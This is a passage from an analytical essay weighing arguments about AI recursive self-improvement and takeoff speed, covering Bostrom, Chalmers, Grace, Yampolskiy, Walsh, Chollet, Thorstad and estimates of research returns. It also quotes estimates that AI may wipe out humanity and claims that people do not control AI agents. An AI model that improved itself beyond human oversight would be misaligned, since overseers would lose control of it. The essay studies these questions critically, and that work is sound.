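At the crossover, the AI contributes as much as the people do, which doubles the total effort. Bostrom calculates that the AI's ability then doubles in 7.5 months. According to the same equation, ability reaches ten times its crossover level 15.5 months after the crossover, a hundred times after 17.7 months and a thousand times just before month 18, when the formula goes to infinity. Without the AI's contribution, a thousandfold gain would have taken about 15 years.

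Once the AI is doing nearly all the work, this equation behaves like the earlier formula with an exponent of 2. It is more explosive than any row in the table because it assumes that recalcitrance falls. Bostrom derives that assumption by treating human effort as constant. If effort had also doubled every 18 months, the same progress would imply constant recalcitrance, and growth after the crossover would be roughly exponential. The example therefore depends on how much extra research past progress required. Economists have tried to measure this with a figure called r, the number of times software efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles.

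Bostrom offers both cases only as illustrations. He claims that the feedback strongly tends to make a takeoff faster than it would otherwise be. That is very plausible, because any useful work by the AI adds to the total effort. But a takeoff that lasted thirty years instead of forty would fit this claim, which is much weaker than his conclusion that a takeoff would probably last between minutes and years.

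### Chalmers's induction

Chalmers reached a similar conclusion without using rates of growth. He used induction, a form of argument in which each case establishes the next, and defined three levels of machine:

- AI is at least as intelligent as an average human.
- AI+ is more intelligent than the most intelligent human.
- AI++ is at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that person is beyond a mouse.

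Chalmers argues that there will be AI within centuries, AI+ within decades after that, and AI++ within decades after AI+. He thinks years would be a reasonable guess for the later steps, but chooses decades to be cautious. The argument allows for defeaters, his term for anything that stops intelligent systems from using their ability to build better ones, such as a war, a shortage of resources, or a decision not to build a successor.

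The step from AI to AI+ needs only a method that people can extend. If the first AI comes from machine learning, people can probably improve the learning algorithm or train the system for longer. Some ways of producing intelligence can't be extended. Human reproduction creates human-level intelligence, but Chalmers remarks that getting better at it doesn't produce geniuses. A more accurate simulation of a brain would be no cleverer than the brain itself, though it might help researchers find a method they could extend.

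The step from AI+ to AI++ relies on induction. Suppose the first AI+ is 10% more intelligent than its creator. If that advantage lets it design a machine 10% more intelligent than itself, the new machine can do the same, and so on. After 49 generations, the latest machine would be more than 100 times as intelligent as the original creator.

Good's argument omits a premise it depends on, the proportionality thesis that design ability rises in proportion to intelligence. Chalmers describes how this might fail. A 10% increase in intelligence might lead to an increase of only 5% in the next generation, then 2.5%, and so on. Every machine would still be more intelligent than its designer, but the series would level off only about 21% above its starting point.

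Chalmers thinks this is perhaps the most serious structural obstacle, but he finds the thesis plausible. He suggests that a 10% increase in ability would lead to many intellectual breakthroughs, so the next increase would be larger than 10%. His evidence is that small differences between people can have very large effects on what they design. He gives the example of Alan Turing, who designed a computer when an average person would have designed nothing important.

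The comparison with Turing is fairly weak evidence. It shows that a better designer can produce a much better machine, but the machine was not a better designer than Turing. Chalmers also has no scale for showing that the difference between Turing and an average person is small, and one successful invention doesn't establish whether the next would be harder.

In *The Singularity: A Reply*, Chalmers answered 26 articles about his argument. The computer scientist Drew McDermott had objected that if each increase in intelligence is exponentially smaller than the last, the series approaches a limit. Chalmers replied that his definitions rule this out, because each new machine must be more intelligent than its creator by at least a fixed margin. That is correct, but the question then becomes whether such a machine would exist at all. Chalmers admits that the proportionality thesis is the key issue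 and that he has no conclusive argument for superintelligence. He was mildly disappointed that none of the commentators had focused on the thesis.

He also retells a parody from a teacher in one of his audiences. In the parody, a superteacher is someone who surpasses every existing teacher at teaching. Since training teachers is a kind of teaching, a superteacher could train even better ones, and a "teaching explosion" would follow. Hardly anyone would believe this. Chalmers observes that a teacher who is 10% better may not produce pupils who are 10% better at teaching, and that the capacity of the human brain may limit the gains. AI designers might escape that limit because they can change the system itself as well as its training. But the parody has the same form as Good's argument, so that form alone can't make an intelligence explosion likely.

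If each of the 49 generations took three months, the series would last about 12 years. If each took a week, it would last less than a year. Chalmers expects the later generations to be quick because the designers would run on hardware much faster than the human brain. He adds that even if intelligence hardly increased, speed and numbers might have much the same effect. He imagines a being that could do in one second what hundreds of geniuses did in five years on the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs.

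The result also depends on how one measures intelligence. Scores of 1, 10 and 100 on one scale become 0, 1 and 2 on a logarithmic scale, so the same machines may satisfy the proportionality thesis on the first scale and fail it on the second. Chalmers answers that the scale should match what people ordinarily mean by intelligence, a reasonable but vague standard.

He has a better answer that doesn't rely on general intelligence. The argument needs only some narrower ability, such as programming, in which better systems can create systems that are better still. Other abilities would improve only to the extent that they depended on it. This version suits today's AI, whose abilities are very uneven. It also allows the loop to begin before a machine reaches human level, as Minsky's 1966 version did. But a machine that became vastly better at programming might still be poor at diplomacy or biology.

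### Grace's reconstruction

Grace rewrote Bostrom's chapter as a list of premises in *Superintelligence 6*, adding some assumptions that the chapter seems to need but doesn't state. In slightly shortened form, her version is:

1. Growth in intelligence equals optimization power divided by recalcitrance.
2. Recalcitrance will probably fall or hold steady when AI reaches human level.
3. Effort will increase after that.
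4. The ratio of effort to recalcitrance will stay high until around the crossover.
5. Either a high ratio will produce explosive growth before the crossover, or the crossover is close.
6. Human-level AI will therefore reach the crossover within minutes to years.
7. After the crossover, effort will climb ever faster as the AI's ability grows.
8. Recalcitrance won't grow much between the crossover and superintelligence.
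9. AI at the crossover will therefore become superintelligent within minutes to years.
10. Human-level AI will therefore probably become superintelligent within minutes to years.

Grace didn't think the argument worked. Its opening premise is true by definition, so it can't be evidence for any particular speed. A glacier's speed also equals the force on it divided by its resistance, if you define resistance the right way. Any information about speed has to come from the other premises, which contain no numbers. For example, "effort will increase" is true whether effort rises by 10% or a millionfold.

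She considered the fifth premise the most controversial. Many technologies have attracted a lot of effort without growing explosively, so a high ratio is not enough by itself. Someone who rejects explosive growth before the crossover has to argue that the crossover is near, but Bostrom doesn't say where it is. A commenter on the post makes the same complaint, pointing out that effort on projects increases all the time without the projects growing to rival the rest of the world in producing what they need.

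Grace also tested the idea that more attention means faster progress, using renewable energy, which she chose before looking at the data. Government funding for it in the OECD countries, a group of mostly rich economies, rose steeply in the early 1980s after the 1979 oil crisis. She found surprisingly little relationship between funding and several measures of technical progress, some of which followed almost straight lines. This is only one example, she didn't investigate further, and research can take years to produce results. But it is a reason not to assume that a sudden increase in a field's funding will speed up progress by the same factor.

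Grace's example shows how far away the crossover can be. Suppose that Google makes its search engine 10% faster to use. Its staff also search the internet, so they work faster too. But if they spend about 0.5% of their working time searching, they save only 0.05% of their working time, and the next improvement arrives 1.0005 times as fast. Google would need nearly 1,400 improvements of that size to double its pace. If it instead supplied almost everything its staff used, including transport, meals and help with organising their thoughts, a 10% improvement in all of it might make them almost 10% more productive.

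By this standard, the important question about an AI is how much of AI research it can do. A system that only writes code could become ten times better at it and still leave people waiting for ideas, experiments and chips. The AI's share of the work may also grow over several years, in which case the loop would have no particular start date.

### Putting numbers on the crossover

In *Singularity, part 3*, which the Foresight Institute, a technology think tank, published in 2009, J. Storrs Hall made a rough estimate of how fast a human-level AI could improve itself. He guessed that about 30,000 people in the United States worked in fields relevant to improving AI, and assumed that together they improved it about as fast as computer hardware was improving. One human-level AI working alone would improve itself at 1/30,000 of that rate, which Hall calls "essentially flat". He thought the AI would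 do better to work as an accountant and use its pay to buy new hardware every year.

This is a good answer if a single machine reaches human level in a basement and redesigns itself overnight, but a much weaker one if the machine's owners can copy it. The training cluster in the earlier example could run 140,000 to 14 million copies of a language model, well above 30,000. On Hall's figures, the first AI that could fully replace a researcher might bring the crossover almost at once, if the copies had enough computing power left for experiments.

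In Hall's smaller version of this case, the 30,000 researchers resign, and their salaries pay for 30,000 copies of an AI that does the same work. Hardware gets cheaper, so the money pays for more copies each year, and the software improves at about the same rate as the hardware. After ten years, the copies do as much work as about 5 billion people. Hall described this as an upper limit on the speed of self-improvement.

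Hall's example doesn't set an upper limit, because it keeps the percentage rate of improvement constant even as the research workforce grows about 170,000-fold. This is exponential growth, the case where the exponent is 1. Bostrom's more dramatic case assumes that doubling the effort doubles the percentage rate, which makes the exponent 2. If Hall's AIs started at the same speed but followed that rule, the formula would diverge after about ten months. Hall and Bostrom therefore disagree about how much extra research effort speeds up progress, and neither gives much evidence for his answer.

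### Are data and hardware the real limits?

In *Don't Fear the Reaper* (2015), Sebastian Benthall, a researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, tried to show that recalcitrance would be high. The paper begins with a version of Bostrom's equation in which recalcitrance rises in proportion to intelligence. Effort and difficulty then grow together, so the rate of improvement approaches a constant, which is the case where the exponent is 0. Intelligence that started at 1 and gained one unit a year would take 99 years to reach 100.

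Benthall writes that Bostrom doesn't mention the possibility that recalcitrance increases with intelligence. This is wrong, since Bostrom describes diminishing returns as increasing recalcitrance. But Benthall is right that a loop doesn't have to be explosive, and that recalcitrance is easier to judge for a particular task than for intelligence in general.

The task he chooses is prediction, because almost any goal requires it. He models a system that starts with some beliefs and updates them as evidence arrives, using Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising probabilities. The system could become better at prediction in four ways:

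- It could calculate the update more accurately, but no calculation can be better than perfect.
- It could calculate faster, up to the limit of its hardware.
- It could start with better prior beliefs, but Benthall defines these as whatever the system has not learned from data, so it has no intelligent way to choose them.
- It could get better data, but that requires dealing with the outside world.

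Benthall concludes that a system can't improve its predictions very far by changing its own software, and would need more hardware and data to go further. He therefore thinks people who worry about an intelligence explosion should pay more attention to the control of computing and data. He grants that his argument is not decisive.

The limits Benthall describes are real, but his argument doesn't establish how far away they are. A program can't be more than perfectly accurate, but for most realistic problems a perfect calculation would take an impractical amount of computing, so programs rely on approximations. A method that gave the same answers with a thousandth of the computing would be an enormous improvement and would break none of his limits. Recalcitrance can therefore be low for most of the progress toward a limit, even if it becomes infinite at the limit itself.

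His argument about prior beliefs fails for a system that designs its successor. An AI can use everything it has learned to choose the new system's starting assumptions. People already do this when they try several designs for a neural network and keep the one that learns fastest. That design contains assumptions the network didn't learn, but its designers learned them from experiments.

The strongest reply to Benthall is that an intelligence explosion doesn't have to come from software alone. Bostrom's equation counts every source of improvement, including new hardware and new information, and he says either of these might make recalcitrance low. An AI that bought chips and ran experiments would still be improving itself. Benthall rules out an explosion only for an AI that can't get new hardware or information, which is a much narrower result than his title suggests.

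Data remains the most serious of his four limits. The error in an estimated average shrinks only with the square root of the number of observations, so making it ten times smaller takes a hundred times as much data. Some data also arrives slowly however clever the observer is, as in a drug trial that follows patients for five years. Grace mentions a similar objection by the writer Kevin Kelly, who argued that faster thinking would not speed up progress very much because slower processes would soon hold it back.

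How much this matters for the loop depends on the kind of data AI research needs. In mathematics and much of programming, an AI can check its own answers and generate useful training data without waiting for real-world results. But testing a new training method usually requires training a model with it, which takes computing power and time. Suppose a researcher spends one day designing each experiment and nine days waiting for the result. An AI that did the design instantly would cut the cycle from ten days to nine, speeding up the research by only 11%. If it also chose its experiments so well that it needed a tenth as many, the research would go about eleven times as fast.

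## Theoretical limits on self-improvement

An AI with plenty of chips and data might still fail to keep improving itself because of limits in physics, mathematics or logic. Yampolskiy's 2015 paper collects many such limits and also lists AI's advantages over human programmers, so both sides of the dispute can draw on it.

### Three levels of self-improvement

Yampolskiy distinguished three things a program might do to its own code.

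- Self-modification changes how the code looks without changing the underlying method. Some computer viruses rewrite themselves in this way to escape detection.
- Self-improvement tunes a program for its task. A genetic algorithm, for example, scores many variants of a solution and breeds new ones from the best. Performance rises, but the basic method rarely changes.
- Recursive self-improvement replaces the method itself, several times over, and each new version is better than the last at producing a successor.

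Programs at the middle level soon run into diminishing returns. Yampolskiy gives the example of a program that makes other programs run faster and is applied to its own code. It might gain 20% on the first attempt, 3% on the second and nothing after a few more. The faster version still looks for the same kinds of savings, so it runs out of them and would have to invent new kinds to keep improving.

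According to Outlook India's *Beyond Human Intelligence*, AI systems now write code, run experiments and analyse results for their developers, but none has yet reached the third level by developing a successor fully autonomously. Yampolskiy called work by mixed teams of people and machines "indirect" recursive improvement. He hesitated to count it as self-improvement while the human members stayed the same.

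### Obstacles to the loop

Yampolskiy thinks the physical limits on computing are still distant, but some problems have limits of their own. Programmers have solved English draughts, so greater intelligence could not improve on a perfect program's play. Other problems have no general solution at all. Many more are probably impossible to solve exactly in a reasonable time. Yampolskiy writes that better answers to these will come from more hardware and not from higher intelligence, but a cleverer method of approximation can also find better answers on the same machine. In AI research itself, nobody is close to a perfect solution.

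Testing is a more serious obstacle. A system that rewrites itself has to test whether the new version is better, and most changes improve it in some areas and worsen it in others. If one version plays better chess and another plays better poker, it is unclear which is more intelligent. The system would also have to test a version more intelligent than itself, which Yampolskiy calls an unsolved problem.

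How hard it is to verify an improvement depends on the task. Playing two chess programs against each other shows which is better, and a mediocre mathematician with proof-checking software can verify a proof she could never have found. Some AI research is also easy to check, since anyone can measure how fast a program runs or how well a model predicts text. But no quick test can establish whether a ten-year research plan is wise. A self-improving system might therefore improve much more at tasks whose results it can measure than at others.

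Yampolskiy also worries about errors that build up over the generations, as mutations do in living things. A bug that does no immediate harm is hard to notice, and enough such bugs could make the system misjudge its successors or break down. If each of the 49 generations in the earlier example from Chalmers had a 1% chance of introducing an undetected fatal error, the chance of completing the series would be about 61%. With a 5% chance, it would be about 8%. These odds assume that nobody can go back, but developers who keep their old versions could return to the last one that worked, though they would lose some time.

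A system may be too complex to understand itself. Yampolskiy calls this the Munchausen obstacle, after the baron who pulled himself out of a swamp by his own hair. A squirrel, for example, can't understand how a squirrel's brain works. The intelligence needed for self-understanding might grow exponentially with complexity, so a system that understood itself at first could lose that ability as it improved. A complete simulation of itself would also use all its memory and leave no room to record the result.

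But a designer may not need to understand a system to improve it. Viet Nam News' *AI tools can bring benefits, but superintelligence poses different risks* (2026) reports a talk in Seoul in which Yampolskiy himself said that people don't fully understand how AI systems make decisions, and that understanding them gets harder as models grow. Developers have still kept making models more capable by changing the training and measuring the results. An AI could work on its successor in the same way.

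Some of the obstacles apply only to a system that requires proof. By Löb's theorem, a sufficiently expressive mathematical system can't prove that everything it proves is true unless it is inconsistent. An AI that had to prove a new version of itself trustworthy before adopting it might therefore never adopt one. Developers who rely on experiments don't face this problem, because they accept evidence short of certainty. The problem is more serious for anyone who wants a guarantee that an AI's goals will survive every rewrite.

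### Where the loop might end

Late in the paper, Yampolskiy asks what would happen if none of these obstacles stopped the loop. His "convergence theory" is that all systems attempting to reach superintelligence would arrive at the same software, whatever they started with. If intelligence has a maximum, different systems would reach it by different routes, and each would then try to shorten its code as much as possible to run faster. If there is a single shortest program with that level of ability, they would all end up with it. He expects this program to be a practical version of AIXI, a mathematical description of an ideal agent that would need infinite computing power.

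Yampolskiy draws sweeping conclusions from this. A single decision-maker might control everything. Systems that arose in different parts of the universe could cooperate without ever communicating, because each could predict the other perfectly. If humanity is slowly moving towards the same final design, people might learn their destiny by studying it.

He calls the theory an intuition and describes how it could fail. Intelligence may have no maximum, several equally short programs may reach the maximum, or systems may specialise in different environments. His inference from fast programs to short ones is also doubtful, since the shortest program for a job is often extremely slow. A program that played chess by examining every possible continuation would be short and would play perfectly, but in practice it would never finish choosing its first move. Fast programs need shortcuts, which make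 them longer, and the best shortcuts depend on the hardware and the task. Even if the theory is right about where self-improving systems end up, it doesn't predict how long they take to get there.

### Mahoney's bound

The obstacles so far might slow self-improvement or end it early, but two formal arguments seem to show that it could never achieve much. Both have roots in *Is there a model for RSI?*, a June 2008 mailing-list message by the programmer Matt Mahoney. Mahoney (2008) asked whether anyone had a working model of recursive self-improvement (RSI) and listed several arguments against the idea. One was that a program can't output another of greater algorithmic complexity. Another was that an agent able to reliably produce a more intelligent one "would already be that smart".

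The algorithmic complexity of a sequence is the length of the shortest program that produces it. A one-line program can print a billion zeros, so their complexity is very low. The results of a billion coin tosses almost certainly have high complexity, because no program much shorter than the full list would reproduce them.

According to Yampolskiy, a 2010 paper by Mahoney proves that the complexity of the nth version of a self-improving program grows no faster than the logarithm of n, written O(log n). Yampolskiy took this to imply that the program could gain very little knowledge in practice. The bound is logarithmic because anyone with the first version can obtain the millionth by running the process that many times. They need only one extra piece of information, the number 1,000,000, which takes 20 binary digits to write, less than three letters of ordinary text take.

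The complexity can therefore rise, but only slightly. Thomas McCabe (2008), in a reply on the same mailing list, quotes Peter de Blanc's example of a machine that copies itself exactly, except that each copy has the next model number. Eventually the number is long enough to make a copy more complex than the first machine. McCabe accepts the example but thinks complexity is the wrong thing to measure, because a billion personal computers can do vastly more than one without being much more complex.

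The game of Go illustrates how much a short program can gain from computation alone. In 2017 DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero taught itself to play far better than any human in three days of games against itself, without any record of human games, as Yudkowsky recounts in MIRI's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017). A trained network contains a very large number of adjusted values, but a short recipe could in principle reproduce all of them. It would give the rules of Go, the learning method, the number of games and a formula for the random choices. Measured by the length of that recipe, the program gained almost no complexity in three days, though it learned more about Go than people had in all their history. The rules already implied that knowledge, but computation was needed to extract it.

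In *What would be the simplest system capable of recursive self improvement*, Mahoney himself asked whether brute-force computation could make up for lesser knowledge. He also conceded, in a message quoted by mailing-list member Denis (2008), that his definitions did not distinguish self-improvement from a simple program with a goal that would do better if it ran longer.

A commenter on *Contra Anton on Kolmogorov complexity and recursive self improvement* gives the bound some support by pointing out that a program needs high complexity to eventually predict every highly complex sequence. But Mahoney's limit holds only for a system that receives no information from outside. By his figures, human genes contain about 10 million bits, while a brain can learn about a billion. People get the additional information from the world, and an AI with access to data could too.

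### A proof by contradiction

Yampolskiy developed the "already that smart" argument into an attempted proof. He supposes that a program that can't solve a certain problem rewrites itself into one that can. The rewriting is then part of how the original program solved the problem, so the original could solve it after all, which contradicts the assumption. He concludes that no program can deliberately give itself the ability to solve a problem it couldn't already solve.

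The weakness of the proof is that it sets no time limit on what a program "can solve". Suppose that a program would need 100 years to solve a problem directly, but can spend a month writing a successor that solves such problems in an hour each. The first solution arrives after a month and an hour, and the next thousand take about six weeks. Under the proof's definition, this is no improvement, because the original program could always have written the successor. But if a program has to solve each problem within a week, only the successor succeeds, and the contradiction disappears.

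*Contra Anton on Kolmogorov complexity and recursive self improvement* makes the related point that a machine may run much faster when built than when its designer simulates it. A chess programmer could in principle play as well as her program by following its code with pencil and paper. If the program examines a million positions a second and she examines one a minute, she would need almost two years to match one second of its play.

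The proof also doesn't account for new information. An AI could run an experiment and learn enough to solve a problem it couldn't solve before, as a student might by reading a book. *A Theoretical Baseline of Recursive Self-improvement*, a page by Wenyi Wang on a university course wiki, describes a restricted kind of self-improving system and argues that it is computable. The result is modest, but it suggests that self-improvement isn't logically impossible. A working system would still have to find useful improvements quickly enough to matter.

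### Walsh's six arguments and Yampolskiy's replies

In 2016 Walsh expected machines to surpass human intelligence in 30 or 40 years, though he thought people might first have to painfully program much of the improvement themselves. He gave six reasons to doubt that runaway growth in machine intelligence would follow.

Walsh argues that speed alone doesn't bring intelligence, since a dog that thinks faster is still unlikely to play chess. Yampolskiy replies that a dog might learn a decent game if someone could train it for thousands of years. He also says that an old Intel 286 processor is too slow to recognise live speech but could do so if it ran faster. He admits that the claim about the dog is speculation, and the processor would need speech software that people had already written. The reply is weak, but the dog is also a poor model for takeoff, because the argument for an intelligence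 explosion begins with an AI that can already do research, and such an AI would be more useful if it were faster. *AGI Safety Literature Review* offers a different answer, based on Sotala's suggestion that better mental representations could let an AI surpass people in the quality of its thinking as well as its speed.

Walsh also complains that believers treat human intelligence as a tipping point for no good reason. Yampolskiy answers that the human level is special because, according to the Church–Turing thesis, a person with unlimited time and paper could compute exactly what a universal computer can. But an ordinary laptop is also a universal computer, apart from its limited memory, and laptops don't redesign themselves. The human level matters instead because a machine that reached it could take over AI research from people.

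Yampolskiy's reply to the argument from physical limits is stronger. Walsh accepts that a machine's limits are probably much higher than a brain's, but sees little reason to think they must be far above human intelligence. Yampolskiy says the limits may be too distant to matter in practice. Neither can establish where they are. Yampolskiy also speculates that physical constants might change over time, which is unnecessary to his reply.

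Yampolskiy's reply about computational complexity is the strongest of the six. Walsh points out that even exponential growth in computing power can't keep up with some problems. If the time needed for an exact answer doubles with each item added to a problem, a machine a million times faster can handle only about 20 more items. No machine can solve undecidable problems, however fast it is. Yampolskiy answers that a superintelligence doesn't have to solve such problems, because it could outdo people on plenty of others. Human researchers have the same limits and still make discoveries. He is too hopeful in suggesting that quantum computers would avoid most of the difficulty, because most researchers don't expect them to solve the hardest of these problems quickly.

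The objection Yampolskiy found strongest was Walsh's distinction between doing a task well and improving one's ability to do it. Walsh noted that by 2016 neural networks had become much better at recognising speech and images but had contributed nothing to the design of neural networks. Yampolskiy's answer relies on the abilities of a superintelligence, so it assumes that one already exists, whereas Walsh was asking how AI would get that far. Later progress is a better answer to Walsh, since AI systems now help to write and test the software behind their successors. But these systems work alongside people, so they don't establish that AI can improve itself without human help.

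### A sum that grows forever, very slowly

Walsh's remaining argument, about diminishing returns, resembles Chalmers's example of shrinking gains. In Walsh's version, each gain is half the last, so a system could improve itself forever and never more than double its intelligence, because 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 and so on never passes 2.

Yampolskiy replies with the harmonic series, 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 and so on. Its terms also shrink towards zero, but its total eventually passes any number you choose, so diminishing returns don't necessarily impose a ceiling. But the total grows so slowly that the lack of a ceiling might make no practical difference. If each term is one generation of AI and each generation takes a month, the timetable is as follows.

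| Total intelligence passes | Terms needed | Time at one a month |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 11 | 11 months |
| 5 | 83 | About 7 years |
| 10 | 12,367 | About 1,030 years |
| 20 | 272,400,600 | About 23 million years |

Even if each machine in the example worked faster in proportion to its intelligence, each generation on the way to 10 would take at least a tenth of a month, so reaching 10 would still take more than a century.

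Walsh's series is no more conclusive. When each gain is half the last, their total approaches twice the first gain, so the ceiling depends on the size of that gain. Walsh assumes a first gain of 50%, which puts the ceiling at double the system's original intelligence. If the first rewrite made the system ten times as intelligent, the ceiling would be 19 times the original level. Separate improvements to hardware, training and code can also multiply each other, even if each soon reaches a limit.

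Yampolskiy adds that a system's discoveries might become more valuable as it improves, and calls this "just as possible" as diminishing returns. He gives no evidence for treating the two as equally likely. Both are mathematically possible, and only the record of actual research can help decide between them.

### Chollet on environment and culture

François Chollet, who created a popular programming library for neural networks, made a different argument against the idea in his 2017 essay "The impossibility of intelligence explosion", much of which Yudkowsky quotes in his reply. Chollet argued that intelligence depends on a body, an environment and a culture as well as a brain. A human brain in an octopus's body might not survive for more than a few days. Children who grow up without human company don't develop human intelligence, and a gifted person born 10,000 years ago had no writing and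 few ideas to learn from. He compared improving only an AI's "brain" to speeding up the conveyor belt in a factory and leaving everything else unchanged.

Chollet also thought that no individual could build a superhuman AI. It would take a whole civilisation a long time, and he saw no reason why one AI could do alone what one person can't. He added that civilisation has been improving its own problem-solving for thousands of years without an intelligence explosion. In AI Podcast Clips' *Scientific Progress is Not Exponential*, he accepts that recursive self-improvement is real but says that improving one part of a system turns another part into a bottleneck.

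Yudkowsky replies that an AI may need some experience of the world, but not decades of it. No person could have reinvented the art of Go alone and then beaten the masters, but AlphaGo Zero did so in three days. He also argues that a large group doesn't always outperform one strong mind, citing a game in which Kasparov beat thousands of players who coordinated their moves online under the guidance of four chess masters.

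Go is an unusually favourable case, however, because the rules are fixed, every game has a clear result, and a computer can play enormous numbers of games without contact with the outside world. A system that designs drugs or chips has to wait longer for results. Culture is less of a barrier than Chollet suggests, because an AI can learn from what civilisation has written down, as language models do.

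Yudkowsky and Chollet disagree less about bottlenecks than their titles suggest. Yudkowsky guesses that computers a thousand times faster would speed up AI progress at most fivefold, and that researchers who thought a thousand times faster might speed it up only fiftyfold. Both guesses imply that most of the extra speed would be wasted, but a fiftyfold speedup would still fit ten years of progress into about ten weeks. Yudkowsky also cites the growth of the world economy against Chollet's claim that self-improving systems can't grow exponentially. It is a good counterexample, but the economy takes decades to double, so it is a poor model for a sudden jump.

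### Yampolskiy's statements since 2024

Yampolskiy is now better known for his estimate of the danger than for his work on self-improvement. On Lex Fridman's podcast in 2024, he put the chance that AI will wipe out humanity within a hundred years at 99.9%, according to Origo's *A mesterséges intelligencia robotjai hamarosan eltörlik az emberiséget a Föld színéről* (2026). Origo contrasts this with a study of more than 2,700 AI specialists that put the risk at 5%. The headline of VladTV's June 2026 interview, *AI Safety Expert Roman Yampolskiy*, also gives the 99.9% figure.

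This estimate doesn't depend on a fast takeoff. Yampolskiy argued on the podcast that no AI system in use has proved completely reliable, so he doubts that anyone can rule out catastrophic mistakes by more advanced ones. A constant risk of about 6.7% a year would compound to 99.9% over a century, even if AI improved gradually.

In Seoul in 2026, Yampolskiy said that people are not in control of AI agents, and recommended narrow tools for specific problems over general superintelligence. He has become very definite about the danger, but his arguments about reliability and control do not address the obstacles he listed in 2015 or specify how long a takeoff would last. They are therefore not evidence that he has changed his mind about either.

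## Do research returns shrink too fast?

Walsh's series of halving gains and Yampolskiy's harmonic series both describe an AI whose improvements shrink, but neither man based his series on evidence of how quickly research gets harder. Economists have tried to measure that rate from past progress, and they also ask whether a growing workforce of AI researchers could offset the added difficulty.

### What r measures

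Their main measure is the returns to research, or r, which is the number of times software efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. Efficiency doubles when software can do the same work with half the computing power. Cumulative effort is all the research done so far, so if a field has had 1,000 researcher-years of work, doubling it takes another 1,000.

Suppose that AI does all the research and the number of chips stays fixed. Each time software efficiency doubles, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers. If r is 1, the next doubling takes twice as much work as the last, but there are twice as many researchers, so it takes the same time. If r is 2, the next doubling takes about 1.4 times as much work, so the researchers finish sooner. If r is 0.5, it takes four times as much work, so they need twice as long.

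In this table the first doubling takes six months, and extra researchers never duplicate each other's work. Ten doublings make the software about a thousand times as efficient.

| r | Work for each doubling, compared with the last | Time for each doubling, compared with the last | Time for ten doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 4 times | 2 times | About 510 years |
| 0.8 | 2.4 times | 1.19 times | 12 years |
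| 1 | 2 times | The same | 5 years |
| 1.2 | 1.8 times | 0.89 times | 3.1 years |
| 2 | 1.4 times | 0.71 times | 20 months |
| 3 | 1.3 times | 0.63 times | 16 months |

Progress speeds up when r is above 1 and slows down when r is below 1, but the slowdown can be gradual. When r is 0.8, a thousandfold gain still takes only 12 years.

The usual formula comes from the economics of innovation. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, write it as

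dA/dt = A^(1−β) × E^λ

where A is the quality of the software and E is the research labour. A larger β means that ideas get harder to find more quickly. λ measures how much extra labour helps, and it is below 1 if researchers working at the same time duplicate each other's efforts. When AI does all the research on fixed chips, E grows in proportion to A. The percentage growth rate of A is then proportional to A^(λ−β), which rises only if λ is larger than β. So r is λ divided by β, and the threshold is 1.

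Chan and colleagues add that r must eventually fall below 1, because software will approach physical and computational limits. An explosion would only require r to stay above 1 long enough to have a significant effect.

### Thorstad's case against rapid growth

In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2024) argues that believers in the singularity assume far too much growth, though he doesn't dispute that AI may approach human intelligence. At 2% a year, intelligence would take almost 350 years to grow a thousandfold. Even if it doubled every two years, it would take twenty years. Most defenders therefore assume faster than exponential growth, and they need it to last until machines are far more intelligent than people. Thorstad calls this an extraordinary claim that needs extraordinary evidence.

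That is a fair demand to make of someone who predicts a thousandfold rise in intelligence within months. It is less of a problem for someone who expects AI to make five years' progress in one, which would still be alarming. AI software has also been improving much faster than 2% a year, so very rapid growth is less surprising in this field than in most.

Thorstad also warns against assuming that fast growth will last. World population rose from 1.6 billion in 1900 to 4 billion in 1975, and a well-known model from 1960 predicted it would become infinite by 2026. In 2019 the United Nations projected it would level off at about 11 billion by 2100. This example is a good reason to distrust any formula that reaches infinity, but growth can still change the world before it levels off.

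His most important argument is that good ideas become harder to find. He compares research to fishing in a deep pond without putting anything back. The easy fish go first, and each later catch takes longer. For every billion dollars of research, adjusted for inflation, American regulators approved more than forty new drugs in the 1950s but fewer than one in the 2000s. Rich countries spent over 60% more on agricultural research in 1991 than in 1971, yet crop yield growth fell by 15%.

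Thorstad's example from computing is Moore's law, the doubling of hardware capacity about every two years. He cites a 2020 study by the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues, *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, which found that research productivity in semiconductors fell eighteen-fold between 1971 and 2014. The industry kept up the pace only by putting far more labour and money into research. A *Summary* of Thorstad's paper adds that even a small fall in productivity becomes large when it compounds over many rounds of self-improvement. If each round cut productivity by 10%, twenty rounds would cut it by almost 90%.

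Thorstad also questions what is supposed to be growing. A quantity that doubles every two years grows about 33 million-fold in fifty years. He thinks anyone who claims AI has become 33 million times as intelligent in that time should explain what they mean by intelligence.

### Why harder ideas don't settle the question

In semiconductors, each doubling of research effort still went with about five doublings of hardware capacity, a return of roughly 5. Capacity doubled about 21 times over those 43 years. Because research productivity fell eighteen-fold, effort had to grow eighteen-fold to keep that pace, which is a little over four doublings.

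Returns were shrinking in Thorstad's sense, since each improvement took more work than the last, but they shrank slowly compared with how much better the chips became. If better chips had automatically supplied proportionally more researchers, research effort would have grown faster than the difficulty. But people did the research, and the number of trained people grows slowly.

This estimate is rough, and it doesn't apply directly to AI software. Chan and colleagues point out that Bloom's study measured effort in dollars, which paid for equipment as well as people. More labour alone would have achieved less. New chips also need factories that take years to build, whereas a company can use better software almost at once.

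The main reply to Thorstad is that AI research effort would grow with AI ability. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI alone has enough computing power to generate about 10¹³ tokens a day. In one test of AI research, models used about 500,000 tokens on tasks lasting up to eight hours. At that rate, OpenAI could run the equivalent of about 20 million researchers, though Chan and colleagues allow for a tenfold error either way. They also assume that an AI as good as an expert would cost no more to run than today's systems, which may be too optimistic.

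They also calculate that software efficiency is improving fast enough to multiply such a workforce a hundredfold within months or years. The number of researchers in the United States took seven decades to grow that much. Thorstad is right that the research will get harder, but his historical examples come from fields where the supply of researchers couldn't grow this quickly. His argument depends on r being below 1 in AI, which the examples don't establish.

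### How researchers have estimated r

Ho and Whitfill (2025) made one of the main sets of estimates for Epoch AI in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*. They used the number of papers published in a field as a stand-in for research effort. To measure its results, they used estimates of how quickly the computing power needed to train a model to a given standard had fallen. They covered language models, computer vision and reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error.

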